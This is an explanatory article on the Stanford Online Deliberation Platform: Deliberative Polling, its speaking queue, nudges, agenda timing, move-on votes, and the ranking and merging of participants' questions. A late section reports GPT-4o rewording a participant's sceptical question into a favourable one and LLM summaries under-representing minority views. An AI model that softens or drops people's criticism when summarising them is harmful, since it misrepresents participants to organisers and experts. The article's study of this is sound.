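# Automated moderation and online platforms for deliberation across countries

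## What a moderator does, and why platforms automate the job

Online deliberation platforms are websites on which small groups of ordinary citizens discuss public questions, usually by video. Under automated moderation, software runs the discussion without a human moderator. It gives people turns to speak, keeps time and moves the group through an agenda. A well-documented example is the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform. Its developers, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, report in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) that it had more than 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025, and they list 54 deliberations with at least 100 people each. Organisers have used it for discussions of solar power in Tokyo and a new constitution in Chile, and to put the same questions about AI agents to people in five countries. In newer systems, a large language model, a program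 that produces text, reads the discussion and writes to the group while people are still talking.

Both sorts of software take over work that a person used to do, and what that work was depends on the kind of meeting.

### Deliberative Polling, step by step

Political scientists call a group of citizens a mini-public if it is chosen to resemble a population and meets to discuss a public question. Citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies are mini-publics, and many of them end with joint recommendations. Deliberative Polling, the method for which Stanford built its platform, ends with a survey instead. James Fishkin, now a professor at Stanford, devised it in 1988. Organisers have since used it more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Stanford's *What is Deliberative Polling?* The aim is to estimate what a population would think about an issue if people had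 the time and information to consider it. An ordinary poll cannot measure that, because most people have little reason to study a policy question when their own opinion will change nothing.

A Deliberative Poll begins with a random sample, typically of 200 to 600 people, who answer a first survey. The organisers then send them briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks these materials for accuracy and balance. In *Deliberative Polling*, Siu writes that the committee for a poll on housing would need housing experts, environmentalists, building contractors, policymakers, civil society groups and residents of the neighbourhoods concerned. She admits that a balanced committee can be hard to assemble. Balance matters because the briefing is the only information that a moderator may introduce into the discussion.

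Next the participants meet, traditionally in one place for one to three days. They discuss the proposals in small groups, and each group draws up questions for a panel of competing experts and politicians, who answer them in front of everyone. At the end the participants fill in the original questionnaire again.

The result is the change between the two surveys. Siu reports that in eight polls on energy that Fishkin's centre and its partners ran in Texas between 1996 and 1998, the share of participants willing to pay more each month for wind and solar power rose from 52 to 84 percent. A rise like that could have causes other than deliberation, such as a news story that broke between the surveys or answering the same questions twice. Researchers therefore usually compare the participants with a control group, which answers both surveys but does not deliberate. Gelauff and colleagues describe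 a Norwegian variant in which two groups deliberated on different topics and each served as the control for the other. This design also addresses the concern that people who agree to spend hours on a platform may differ from people who do not.

### The moderator's duties

Because the survey is the result, the conversation does not have to reach a conclusion, and this shapes the moderator's whole job. The *Online Deliberative Polling Facilitator's Guide*, from a project sponsored by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the job in unusual detail. The plan was for groups of twelve, each with a human facilitator, to meet online for four 75-minute sessions on obesity treatment and hospital quality.

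The facilitator had to open the discussion, bring it back when it strayed, and keep time so the group covered the whole agenda. She also shared out the speaking time by inviting quiet members to give a view and thanking talkative ones before turning to somebody else. If the group argued only one side of a proposal, she asked what people on the other side would say.

Much of the guide, however, covers what facilitators should not do. They were not to give opinions, even through a facial expression, and they were to introduce themselves only by name. They were also not to add information from outside the briefing or correct false statements. When a participant got a fact wrong, the facilitator was to wait for the others to correct it. If nobody did, she could mention the relevant page of the briefing or, if there was none, suggest the point as a question for the experts. The reasoning is that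 anyone who corrects a participant has joined the argument. Facilitators were not to call for shows of hands except to choose the group's questions for the panel, and they were to sit through silences until a participant spoke.

Because of this restraint, some false claims will survive to the second survey, since each group prepared only two questions, the panel would probably reach one of them, and an expert had about two minutes to answer. Fishkin accepts that risk to keep the organisers' own views out of the result.

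Moderators in some other traditions do more to guide the group. The National Issues Forums Institute (NIFI), an American organisation that trains people to lead community discussions, also expects moderators to be neutral. NIFI's *Introduction to Moderating for Deliberation* (2025) teaches them not to agree or disagree with participants or bring in their own experiences. But these forums are supposed to identify common ground for decisions and action, and the moderator encourages the group to settle on a direction. In a Deliberative Poll, that encouragement would distort the measurement by pulling each person's private answers towards those of the group. Gelauff and colleagues describe Deliberative Poll moderators as not even rephrasing what participants have said.

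Two moderators can both be neutral on the issue and still do different jobs, so anyone who claims that software moderates "as well as a human" has to specify which of the two jobs they mean.

### The people outside the room

A few hundred participants are enough for a statistical estimate. Why, then, would anybody want thousands of groups?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017) argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that deliberation acts as what she calls a filter on opinion, which makes the participants a less accurate mirror of the population. She accepts that a good random sample mirrors the population at the start. The participants then read, question experts and change their minds, often a great deal. That is the purpose of the exercise, but it also means that by the end they no longer think like the people who were not invited.

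In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) argues against giving mini-publics the power to make binding decisions. Supporters say citizens can trust a mini-public because its members are people like them. Lafont replies that the sample will split on any contested issue. The minority will have read the same briefing and heard the same experts as the majority, yet reached the opposite conclusion, so someone who did not take part cannot know which side she would have taken. Lafont calls following the majority anyway "blind deference", which means deferring to people without any reason to expect that their decisions will match those you would have made with the relevant information. Her example is a voter who picks a representative by tossing a coin.

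Lafont denies only that a Deliberative Poll's findings have authority over people who took no part. She concedes that a well-run poll can reveal what the majority would think if it were informed, and she would like minorities to use such findings to challenge settled opinion. Shao Ming Lee disputes even this limited objection, defending binding mini-publics on the ground that their members remain ordinary citizens, accountable and connected to the wider public. Still, a Deliberative Poll that only advises, as most do, is much less open to Lafont's objection than one that decides.

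Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman had already proposed a more drastic remedy: letting everybody deliberate. In The American Prospect, they called for a new national holiday, Deliberation Day, two weeks before each presidential election. It would open with a televised debate between the candidates. Citizens would then meet in their neighbourhoods in groups of 15, work out the questions the debate had left open, and take them to a larger assembly. The Center for American Progress' *Deliberation Day* describes assemblies of 500 people and a payment of $150 per person. A review in The New York Review of Books adds that the holiday would last two days, with half the electorate free to attend on each, and that attendance would be voluntary.

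Ten million participants would cost $1.5 billion in payments alone and would fill about 667,000 groups of 15. Because attendance is voluntary, participants would not be a random sample. The plan therefore gives up part of what makes a Deliberative Poll informative in order to include more people.

Some theorists doubt that deliberation can grow this large. *Reason Against the Machine* (Shortall, Itten and colleagues, 2021), a review of 85 publications on the design of online deliberation, cites Lafont as one of them. She argues that with more participants, each gets less chance to explain a view or have a question answered, and that publicity attracts people with no real interest in the discussion. Splitting participants into rooms of a dozen largely solves the first problem, but does not change who joins or why. Gelauff and colleagues, who favour large-scale deliberation, acknowledge that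 its benefits at that scale still need to be demonstrated.

### Why human moderators limit scale

Moving a deliberation online saves a lot of money even without automation, because nobody has to pay for travel, hotels or a venue. Organisers can hold a two-hour session on one narrow question, where they once had to fill a weekend to justify the expense. Participants do lose the coffee breaks and shared meals at which they get to know one another, and the Stanford developers say they have not managed to replace these. The health agency's online plan still put a facilitator in every group. Automation addresses the cost of these facilitators, which grows with every room.

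Somebody has to recruit these moderators, train them and pay them. Shortall and colleagues cite an estimate of one human moderator for every 20 users in large online discussions, and each room in a Deliberative Poll holds fewer people than that. Alice Siu, of Fishkin's centre, said in Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020) that her team dreamed of having "hundreds of thousands of groups" deliberating at once, and that training even thousands of moderators would be too hard.

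Human moderation is harder still when participants speak many languages. In 2007, a Europe-wide Deliberative Poll with just over 360 participants needed discussions in 23 languages. In December 2022, the Stanford platform hosted a deliberation on bullying in the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) across 32 countries and 19 languages. Gelauff and colleagues count 1,736 scheduled hours across its rooms. Human moderation would have required trained staff for all of those hours, split into 19 language groups that all applied the same restraint.

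Shortall and colleagues point to research in which moderators' beliefs and values introduced bias into discussions. Even without bias, one moderator will interrupt a long speech after a minute and another after three, so two groups with the same agenda get different treatment. Software can apply one set of rules to every room, which helps anyone who wants to compare rooms or countries. But a flaw in the program will also affect every room, while the quirks of fifty moderators working in fifty rooms may partly cancel out.

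Ashish Goel, one of the Stanford developers, told Stanford HAI that a human moderator can read body language, knows which topics will be sensitive and can sense the undercurrents in a room. In his view, software cannot do this well, though it can prompt every participant privately at the same time, which no human moderator could do.

### Three kinds of software under one name

The simplest automated moderator follows fixed rules. It gives each speaker a set time, keeps a queue, and moves to the next agenda item when the time is up or the group votes to move on. The software can do all of this without processing what anyone has said.

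AI tools can support such rules. One tool turns speech into a transcript, another scores the transcript for abusive language, and a third tracks which arguments from the briefing the group has barely discussed. These tools classify and count, and a rule or a human supervisor determines what happens next. The Stanford platform works this way, and its developers describe their approach to AI in live discussions as guarded.

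A language model that facilitates, by contrast, composes new sentences about the subject. It may write a question for the group, summarise the discussion so far or draft a statement on which members might agree. On a rule-based platform, even one with AI tools attached, people vet the arguments on the screen beforehand, whereas a language model's summary can reach the group unchecked. The summary also rephrases what participants said, which Fishkin's moderators were trained not to do. Drafting a common statement introduces a search for agreement, which Deliberative Polling leaves out on purpose.

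People use "AI moderator" for all of these. In 2020, Stanford HAI called the Stanford system a "chatbot", although its main parts were a speaking queue, a 45-second limit and a timed agenda. A study in which an "AI moderator" matched a human one may therefore have tested little more than a speaking queue and a timer. Such a study is not evidence about a language model that talks to the group.

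## How the Stanford platform runs a discussion without a human moderator

The Stanford platform also relies mostly on a speaking queue and a timer to moderate discussion. Small rules about who speaks next or how many votes end a topic replace a moderator's judgement. Gelauff and colleagues describe these rules in enough detail to follow a participant through a session and work out what happens when a room goes quiet or runs late.

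The developers started from Fishkin's method and decided that people would talk live by video in groups of 5 to 20, with many groups working through the same agenda at once. Participants would need only a web browser. In early pilots, groups of 8 to 15 worked best, though the developers now think the ideal size varies with culture and topic. They also learned that participants needed a helpdesk for technical problems. A text chat beside the spoken discussion proved distracting, so the platform keeps everyone to one spoken conversation.

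Organisers do much of the moderating in advance, when they prepare the agenda. It typically has three to six items, each a proposal with vetted arguments for and against. While a group discusses an item, the main arguments about it stay on the screen next to the video. The developers report that in most cases this display and a recorded introduction to each item were enough to keep the conversation on topic.

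### From the link to the first proposal

Each participant has a personal page that lists her sessions. A few minutes before a session starts, a link appears there to what the developers call a roomgroup, a set of rooms with the same agenda, language and time slot. Usually the software, not the organisers, assigns participants to rooms. It draws at random from the people who have arrived, filling each room to a target size before starting the next. If there are too few people left for a room of the minimum size, they wait until more arrive.

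In the first version, organisers assigned everyone to a room beforehand and sent out the links, but they could not predict who would turn up. If 60 people sign up and 40 come, six rooms planned for ten may end up with nine people in one and four in another. The platform now places people after they arrive, which keeps the rooms at roughly the same size.

It also makes the assignment a little less random. Most people arrive on time, and the software distributes them all at once. Latecomers go into whatever rooms are still filling, so they can end up together in the last few rooms. If latecomers differ from the rest, perhaps because they have small children or an old computer, those rooms will differ too. Researchers who compare rooms need to check for this, and since January 2026 the platform has logged how it placed each person. Some time after the start, the software stops placing people,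 and a supervisor has to find room for anyone who comes later.

Once enough people are in the room, they watch a welcome video, if the organisers made one, and then instructions on what the buttons do. Next they introduce themselves, partly to practise using the speaking button. A recorded voice then presents the first proposal and the discussion begins.

### The speaking queue

Everyone's microphone starts muted. To talk, a participant clicks "Request to Speak". If nobody is speaking, her microphone opens, her picture grows and a clock starts counting down from 45 seconds. If somebody is already speaking, she joins a queue that the whole room can see. When her turn ends, she can join the back of the queue to speak again.

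This makes the conversation slower than people are used to. Someone who joins behind four others may wait three minutes, plus whatever remains of the current turn, and by then several people have spoken since the point she wanted to answer. For urgent matters, a second button, "Interrupt Speaker", stops the speaker's clock and opens her microphone alongside the speaker's for 15 seconds. She then has to wait another 15 seconds before she can interrupt again. According to the developers, people use the button mostly to report sound problems or ask for a quick clarification, so it does little to speed up an argument.

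If all ten people in a room keep rejoining the queue, each gets a turn about every seven and a half minutes. But the queue divides the time only among those who click to join it, so three talkative people can fill an entire agenda item between them. If nobody else asks for the floor, one person can take several turns in a row, because the 45-second limit applies to each turn and not to a person's total speaking time.

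A weighted queue would make participation more equal by, for instance, moving someone who has hardly spoken ahead of someone on her sixth turn. Gelauff and colleagues describe such a queue as slightly more equitable but more opaque, and tests of early prototypes favoured the transparent version. One of their design principles is that participants should be able to see that the procedure is fair. Anyone can check this in a plain queue, which serves people strictly in order, by looking at the screen. A participant who watched others pass her in a weighted queue would have to trust a calculation she could not see, and might suspect that she was being held back for her opinions. The plain queue gives up some equality to avoid that suspicion, and the platform uses a different feature to draw out quiet people.

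### Speaking nudges and the experiment built into them

The platform shows a quiet participant a private pop-up that encourages her to speak and draws attention to the button. The developers call this a speaking nudge.

The platform prompts everyone in the room to speak when nobody has spoken for 20 seconds. It prompts an individual participant after a set period of silence, typically 180 seconds, and a supervisor can also send her a prompt manually unless she has just received one. Organisers can change both waiting times, and in 2024 the developers gave the limit for a silent room as 30 seconds. With either limit, the software intervenes sooner than the health agency's facilitators, who were supposed to sit through silences.

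The software draws one text at random from up to 20 in each language. Some are general questions about the proposal. Others include the participant's name, and a few are questions about what she thinks of a quoted argument from the agenda. The software picks the argument that it estimates, from the live transcript, the group has discussed least. Questions about these arguments are the closest the platform comes to the facilitator's question about what people on the other side would say. People vetted the arguments beforehand, but the software determines who sees which one and when, and that might influence what the group discusses next.

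To test whether nudges work, the developers have since 2022 had the software randomly skip some of them, typically 15 percent. For example, a participant who stays silent for three minutes qualifies for a nudge but may not receive one. Because chance alone determines which qualifying participants receive a nudge, the developers can compare the two groups as a randomised experiment during ordinary deliberations.

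*Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 27,899 nudges and 5,222 skipped nudges from English-language rooms, counting how often the participant asked to speak within the next 30 seconds. Participants did so after 2,929 of the nudges, a little over 10 percent, and after 6.4 percent of the skipped ones. The researchers report a 65 percent relative increase, but the absolute difference is about four percentage points, or one extra request to speak for about every 24 nudges. A person's first nudge works best, with a response rate of around 15 percent. By the fourth, people ask to speak about as often as they do without a nudge.

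The researchers tested whether people nudged to speak by a pop-up had less of value to say, and found practically no difference. They had the language model GPT-4 rate contributions from 1 to 5 on whether they gave examples, introduced new ideas, built on earlier statements and were likely to improve the discussion that followed. They first compared the model with eight research assistants on 30 contributions. Its ratings were closer to the assistants' average than a single assistant's were, but the combined ratings of three assistants were always closer still. Contributions that followed a nudge then scored between 0.03 and 0.07 points higher than those that followed a skipped one. Among 607 people who had spoken both with and without a nudge, the difference was also close to zero.

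Judging by the response rates, about three in five of the people who spoke after a nudge would have spoken anyway, so the average quality score mostly reflects their contributions. If the others had scored half a point lower, the average would have dropped by only about 0.2. But it did not drop at all, so any loss of quality is probably small. The experiment cannot show whether the extra contributions helped the discussion as a whole, because it follows each nudge for only half a minute.

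From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault kept all nudges off participants' screens while the log recorded them as shown. Twelve of the 54 large deliberations that Gelauff and colleagues list, with around 6,100 participants in total, took place entirely within that period. They included an experiment in Nepal and the forums on AI agents and AI wearables in India and the United States. Anyone who studied those logs without knowing about the fault would conclude that people had learned to ignore nudges. Researchers can catch such an error by comparing responses to "shown" and skipped nudges, which should occur at the same rate if neither kind appears on screen.

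### Dividing the time between proposals

All rooms have to finish together, because their members usually go on to a joint session with experts. At the same time, the developers want each group to be able to leave a topic once it has run out of things to say. They reconcile the two by recalculating the schedule at the start of every item:

time for the next item = time left for discussion × planned duration of that item ÷ planned durations of all remaining items, including that one

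Suppose a group has 55 minutes left, not counting the 15 minutes that the software reserves for choosing questions for the experts. The organisers planned three items at 20, 20 and 10 minutes. The first gets 55 × 20 ÷ 50, or 22 minutes. After 19.8 minutes, which is 90 percent of that time, the software displays a prompt to check whether participants have covered all the arguments and points them to a "Move On" button. The prompt returns at 22 minutes. If they are still talking at 26.4 minutes, or 120 percent, the software ends the item. Every item on an agenda can run over like this except the last, which has to end at 100 percent.

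Suppose the group leaves the first item after 16 minutes. The remaining 39 minutes are split between two items planned at 20 and 10, so the second gets 39 × 20 ÷ 30, or 26 minutes. Time saved on one proposal goes to the later ones, and running over shortens them in the same way, as the last column shows.

| Item | Planned minutes | Group uses exactly the time it gets | Group leaves item 1 after 16 minutes | Items 1 and 2 both run to the 120% limit |
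|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 16 | 26.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 | 26 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 5.7 |

A group that overruns twice has about half as much time for its third proposal as a group that keeps to the schedule. It has even less if people are still in the queue when an item ends, because they still get their turns, and five of them could take nearly four minutes. Organisers who save their most difficult proposal for last risk having many rooms rush it. The software treats rooms alike only in that it applies the same formula to each, and one room may spend 16 minutes on a proposal that another discusses for 26.

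### The vote to move on

Any participant can click "Move On", which starts a private poll of the room. The proposal to move on passes if at least two people vote for it and they make up more than half of those who respond.

In a room of ten, ending an item therefore takes six votes if everyone responds, but only two if just two or three people respond. The other seven or eight may have been listening to the speaker or reading the arguments. A two-to-two tie would not end the item.

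The low bar has some merit. If the software counted everyone present, people who ignore pop-ups or have left their desks could keep the rest on a topic that nobody wants to discuss any longer. The harm is also limited, since those in the queue get to finish and the remaining time goes to other proposals. A participant whose proposal to move on fails cannot repeat it straight away, so she cannot wear the group down. But the low bar is harder to defend early in a discussion, when two impatient people could close a proposal before the group has reached half of the arguments. Everyone would still be asked about that proposal in the survey at the end.

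The developers seem to have had similar concerns. In October 2024 they added an experimental setting that requires a larger majority early in an item, and a month later they began testing other wordings for the poll. Since May 2025 the platform has also logged the result of each vote with the time elapsed, so researchers can check how often a few people closed a discussion.

None of these polls ask what participants think of the proposal itself, in keeping with Deliberative Polling's rule against shows of hands on the issues. The polls are anonymous, so participants don't have to tell the group that they are bored.

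### What the AI does and what people do

The queue, the clock and the vote work without AI. AI produces the live transcript, which the software uses to score each contribution for toxicity (abusive language) and relevance to the topic, and to track the arguments. If the speech recognition transcribes a participant incorrectly, the scores will also be inaccurate.

The platform relies on software, participants and a human supervisor to handle abuse. In the design that Stanford HAI described in 2020, a high toxicity score started a poll of the people who were not speaking. If most of them agreed that the speaker was being offensive, the platform cut her off for a few minutes. Today a poll starts after a high score, a match with a list of forbidden words, or a participant's complaint that someone is abusive or off-topic. The poll leaves out the person who complained and the person she complained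 about. Its result now goes to a human supervisor, who investigates and decides what to do. This gives some protection to a participant with an unpopular opinion, because the supervisor can read the transcript and listen to the recording before acting. Under the older rule, a hostile majority could have silenced her once the software had flagged something she said.

A monitoring page shows supervisors every room, how many people are in it, where it is on the agenda and how long ago someone last spoke. Supervisors can enter a room unseen, but to speak they must join as a visible participant. They can send participants private messages, temporarily stop them from speaking or permanently remove them from the platform. They can also start a vote to move on, override its result, put a message on everyone's screen or send a room back to the beginning. Most events have a few supervisors, a few helpers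 who can observe but not intervene, and at least one person at the helpdesk.

"Without a human moderator" means that no moderator sits in each room. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) uses "self-moderating" in this sense and describes the moderation as partly automated and partly assisted by users. More recently the Stanford researchers have preferred "AI-assisted" to "AI-facilitated", because the software leaves the crucial judgments to the group. Participants say whether they have discussed a proposal enough and whether a remark was out of line. The name is fair in that respect, but it overstates the AI's role, since the vote to move on is simple counting. It also leaves out the organisers, who chose the topics and arguments, and the supervisors, who can overrule the group.

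The developers are more willing to use AI before and after a discussion than during it. They think language models could draft agendas, which experts would check, and sort through the questions that groups submit. During a discussion, they want a person to approve most AI-based interventions, especially those whose effect on the conversation would be hard to reverse. This caution may become somewhat harder to maintain as the tools get cheaper. Gelauff and colleagues put the cost of having GPT-4 rate every contribution in a 45-minute discussion at less than $4 in 2024, with each rating taking under two seconds, and they suggested using such ratings to adjust discussions in progress. Intervening based on a model's ratings of what people said would be a bigger step than intervening based on how long they had been silent.

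### What the platform gives up

The platform never summarises a discussion, asks participants to explain themselves or corrects mistakes. Fishkin's human moderators do not summarise or correct people either, so less is lost by replacing them than it may seem.

Gelauff and colleagues match each guideline for human moderators to a feature of the software. For example, moderators are instructed not to correct false statements. The software likewise takes no position, and it shows everyone the vetted arguments at the relevant time.

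A human facilitator who noticed that a false claim had gone unchallenged could at least refer the group to the briefing or the experts. The Stanford software displays the same arguments whether or not anyone has just contradicted them. A correction has to come from another participant, who must know the facts, click the button and wait her turn. If four people are ahead of her, the false claim may stand for three minutes or more while the others respond to it.

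The lack of follow-up questions is probably a greater loss. When a participant says only that a plan "won't work", a good facilitator can ask why, and the answer may be the most useful thing the group hears. The software cannot ask why. It can show her a general question, such as what someone who disagrees with her would say, but the question is the same whatever she has just said. If she never gives her reasons, the group will hear them only if another participant asks.

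Organisers can review nearly everything the system can present to a group before the event, including each argument, each recorded introduction and all 20 nudge texts, in every language. They can also have a committee check this material for balance. The main exception is supervisors' messages. The developers also see a benefit in having no moderator, because participants then talk to one another rather than to someone in charge.

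### Growth and changes since 2018

The platform began in 2018 with small pilots, and by early 2020 the developers had used it mainly in classrooms. That April it hosted its first deliberation with more than 100 people, the Tokyo poll on solar power, which had 157 participants. In an interview for the *2020-21 Magic Grant Profile* of the Brown Institute, which helped to fund the project, Sakshuwong recalled that the team used to assign people to groups one by one and could host only two or three groups at a time. Automating the assignment and the servers raised this to 50. He wanted hosting 100,000 participants to take no more work than hosting ten.

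The largest deliberation so far, on bullying in the metaverse, had 7,863 participants. The next largest, a single session on civil rights and responsibilities in the United States in October 2025, had 3,028. Dividing the hours people spent in the rooms by the hours scheduled gives an average of about 11 people per room in the first and six in the second, which is below the size the developers recommend.

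These figures include everyone the software assigned to a room. Published results usually cover fewer people because they leave out those who did not complete both surveys. Not all of the platform's 30,000 participants took part in a Deliberative Poll. Some events were school or university exercises, whose organisers wanted a mix of students and did not need a representative sample.

The platform's rules have changed over time, which matters for anyone relying on older studies. Gelauff and colleagues based their 2023 evaluation on a Japanese Deliberative Poll, presumably the Tokyo event, since it was the only large one in Japan in those years. At that time the platform did not yet place people at random on arrival, vary the text of its nudges or quote under-discussed arguments in them. It began doing all three between March 2021 and May 2022. Organisers can also switch off the queue, the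 agenda management or both, so two events on the platform in the same month may have run under different rules.

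## How many small groups produce one list of questions

Most sessions on the platform end with each group choosing questions for a panel of experts. If 100 groups send two questions each, that makes 200, and the panel may have time for about ten. Whoever picks those ten determines what all participants hear from the experts before taking the second survey.

### Fifteen minutes in each room

In the last 15 minutes, participants first write one question each, all at the same time. Since November 2023, the software has submitted the drafts of participants who are still typing when time runs out, if the drafts are long enough.

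Everyone then ranks the questions by importance, by dragging them or clicking arrows. Since July 2020, each participant has seen them in a different random order, so that people who don't bother to rank don't all leave the same question at the top. The ranking sets the order in which the group edits the questions, with the most popular first in case time runs out, but doesn't eliminate any. For each question, the other participants suggest improvements, the author changes the wording, and the group votes to move on. If writing and ranking take five minutes, a group of ten has about seven minutes for editing, or 42 seconds per question. In July 2025 the developers added an experimental setting that lets participants edit several questions in parallel.

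About three minutes before the end, the participants rank the questions again to choose one for the panel, and then once more to choose another.

### How the software counts the rankings

The software combines the rankings using the Borda score. In its usual form, each participant's last-ranked question gets no points, the second to last gets one, and so on up the list. With three questions, first place is worth two points and second place one. The question with the most total points wins.

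Suppose five people have discussed a plan for solar power and written three questions. One asks how much household bills will rise, another how other cities paid for their panels, and another what happens at night. They rank them as follows:

| Participants | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Bills | Other cities | Night |
| Two people | Night | Other cities | Bills |
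| One person | Other cities | Bills | Night |

"Other cities" gets 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 points, "Bills" gets 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, and "Night" gets 0 + 4 + 0 = 4. The winner is only one person's first choice and would have come last if everyone had voted for a favourite. It has the highest Borda score because nobody ranked it last, which is reasonable for a question asked on behalf of the whole group. But this scoring can also put a question at a disadvantage when two people badly want it answered and the others find it dull.

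The example also shows why participants rank twice. "Bills" came second, so a single ranking would have sent the panel two questions about money. When participants rank the remaining two questions, the person who asked about other cities may feel that costs are now covered and switch to "Night", which would then win by three to two.

Like most voting methods, this one can give people a reason to rank dishonestly. The two supporters of "Bills" might put its main rival, "Other cities", last. If both did so in the first ranking, "Bills" would still have 5 points and "Other cities" would fall to 4, but "Night", which they like least, would rise to 6 and win. To rank tactically, participants need a good guess about how everyone else will rank, and they have only a few minutes to make one.

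### Merging the rooms' questions

Moderators used to choose the final questions by hand, sometimes putting several near-identical ones to the panel together. In April 2025 the Stanford developers added the Superquestion Generator, a tool that looks for similar questions across rooms and produces a short list to represent them. Organisers can have it pick from participants' questions or have a language model write new ones. Gelauff and colleagues report that this takes minutes, so participants can go straight from their rooms to the panel and fewer drop out in between.

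Organisers also choose whether the tool gets every question or only the top few from each room, which can change the result a lot. Suppose 30 of 300 participants want to ask how a plan would affect disabled people. If everyone is randomly assigned to 30 rooms of ten, each room will have about one of those 30 people, whose question will probably lose. If only the winning questions go forward, the topic may disappear even though one participant in ten raised it. If the tool gets all 300 questions, those 30 form an obvious cluster, but the rooms' final votes then have no effect.

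When the language model is switched on, sentences that no participant wrote can reach everyone, which the platform otherwise avoids. However, the model writes after the rooms have closed, and an administrator can read the list before the experts do. The Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for a group to agree on, has a much more direct role in what the group concludes.

### A test of representation

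*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025; later presented at the ACM Web Conference 2026) proposes a way to check whether a short list represents the participants. It uses a standard from voting theory called justified representation. If *n* participants share *k* slots, there is one slot for every *n/k* people, so 300 participants with 10 slots have one for every 30. Among any 30 people who share an interest in one question, at least one should therefore be represented.

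To make this exact, the researchers give each participant a value for every question, and they take her value for a list to be her value for the best question on it. A list fails if there is a group of at least *n/k* people and a submitted question for which:

lowest value that anyone in the group gives the question > highest value that anyone in the group gives the list

This standard is modest. If exactly 30 people share an interest and one of them finds a good match on the list, it doesn't entitle the other 29 to one.

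De and colleagues also grade lists by dividing the size of the largest overlooked group by *n/k*. In the example, an overlooked group of 15 gives a score of 0.5 and one of 45 gives 1.5. Lower scores are better, and any score below 1 meets the standard.

The researchers have to estimate the values because nobody asked participants what they thought of questions from other rooms. They use embedding models, which turn each question into a series of numbers so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. They assume that the closer a question's numbers are to those of the question a participant wrote, the more she wants it answered. To check the models, they used pairs of questions from the website Quora that people had labelled as having the same meaning or different meanings. Given one pair of each kind, the models rated the matching pair as more similar about 87 percent of the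 time.

With these values, a computer can quickly check any list. Finding the best list is much harder because there are more than a quintillion ways to choose 10 questions from 300. De and colleagues use an integer program, a standard optimisation method that searches for the best list without trying every list.

### What the audit found

The researchers applied the test to 12 sessions on the Stanford platform. Eight came from America in One Room, a 2023 deliberation on reforming American democracy, and four from forums on AI that Stanford ran with Meta in 2023 and 2024. Each session had 48 to 293 submitted questions and 7 to 11 slots.

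The researchers compared the moderators' original lists with random draws, with the integer program's choice of participants' questions, and with lists written by the language model GPT-4o. They gave GPT-4o all the questions at once and asked for specific, concise ones that covered them as fully as possible. They repeated this 100 times per session, with the questions in a different order each time, and recorded both the average and the best score. The table averages their results over the 12 sessions.

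| How the list was made | Average score (lower is better) | Range across sessions | Sessions that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw (average of 100) | 1.25 | 1.08–1.46 | 12 |
| Human moderator | 1.10 | 0.74–2.23 | 6 |
| GPT-4o (average of 100) | 0.82 | 0.55–1.05 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (best of 100) | 0.44 | 0.28–0.58 | 0 |
| Integer program, participants' own questions | 0.37 | 0.24–0.53 | 0 |

The moderators' lists failed in half of the sessions, and in three they scored no better than the average random draw. The worst was a session on AI chatbots with 293 questions and 11 slots. Any group of 27 should have had some representation there, but the score implies that the moderator's list left a group of about 60 unrepresented.

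The best of 100 lists from the language model consistently beat the moderators' lists. De and colleagues conclude this about the model's lists in general, but the average GPT-4o list scored worse than the moderator's in two sessions, clearly so in one (1.05 against 0.83). An organiser who uses the first list a model writes may therefore gain little. Most of the improvement comes from producing many lists and using the audit to choose among them.

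The best GPT-4o list beat the integer program in three sessions, tied in three and lost in six. A model can win because a question it writes may match several submitted questions fairly well. GPT-4o lost in all four AI sessions, which had the most questions. In those sessions, the integer program may also take too long for a panel that is waiting to start.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the moderators. The integer program minimises the score that the researchers report, and they picked the best GPT-4o list by the same score. The moderators did not know about this score and may have been looking for questions that the experts could answer well.

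The scores also depend on the embedding model. When De and colleagues chose lists using one model and scored them with another, every list still met the standard, but some scores rose sharply. In the other session on AI chatbots, the integer program's list went from 0.27 to 0.79. The moderator's list had scored 0.83 with the original model, and the researchers don't report its score with the other models. Software seems able to find lists that meet the standard, but how far they surpass a moderator's is less certain.

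### What a good score can hide

A rewritten question can keep the original's topic but drop its criticism. In the first session of America in One Room, one of the questions the moderator chose was "How can we trust the PR system to actually vote for the people?" (PR is proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes.) GPT-4o's best list included "How would proportional representation impact party systems and mitigate political polarization?" on the same subject. The participant doubted that the system would serve voters, but the rewritten question is worded as if it would reduce polarization. Another question on GPT-4o's list is about fair enforcement and corruption, so some of the distrust remains, but none is about whether voters can trust proportional representation. GPT-4o's list scored 0.42, and the moderator's scored 0.84.

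The audit is poorly suited to catching this. A hostile question and a friendly one about the same reform share most of their vocabulary, so an embedding model may well place them close together. The Quora test shows that the models can usually recognise a duplicate, but it doesn't show that they can detect whether a question is still as critical as it was.

Evidence from a related task suggests the concern is realistic. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a benchmark in which 18 language models summarised 3,000 opinions that Americans wrote on ten public questions. The summaries systematically under-represented minority positions. The order of the opinions also biased the summaries, which is a good reason to shuffle the questions as De and colleagues did. Having another language model check for lost criticism may not help much, because models' ratings of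 summaries correlated only weakly with those of human readers, never above 0.4.

The audit treats each question as a voter, so it also leaves out people who submit nothing. Gelauff and colleagues count 1,602 participants in the 2023 forum on AI chatbots, but the two audited sessions contain only 565 questions, so over 1,000 participants had no influence on the score. If people who find it hard to put a question in writing have different concerns from the rest, a list could get a perfect score without covering those concerns.

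Participants could judge some of this themselves. The platform already shows organisers which submitted questions most resemble each superquestion, so organisers could ask the people who wrote those questions whether the new wording still covers what they wanted to know. De and colleagues suggest a similar check of their estimated values during a live deliberation.

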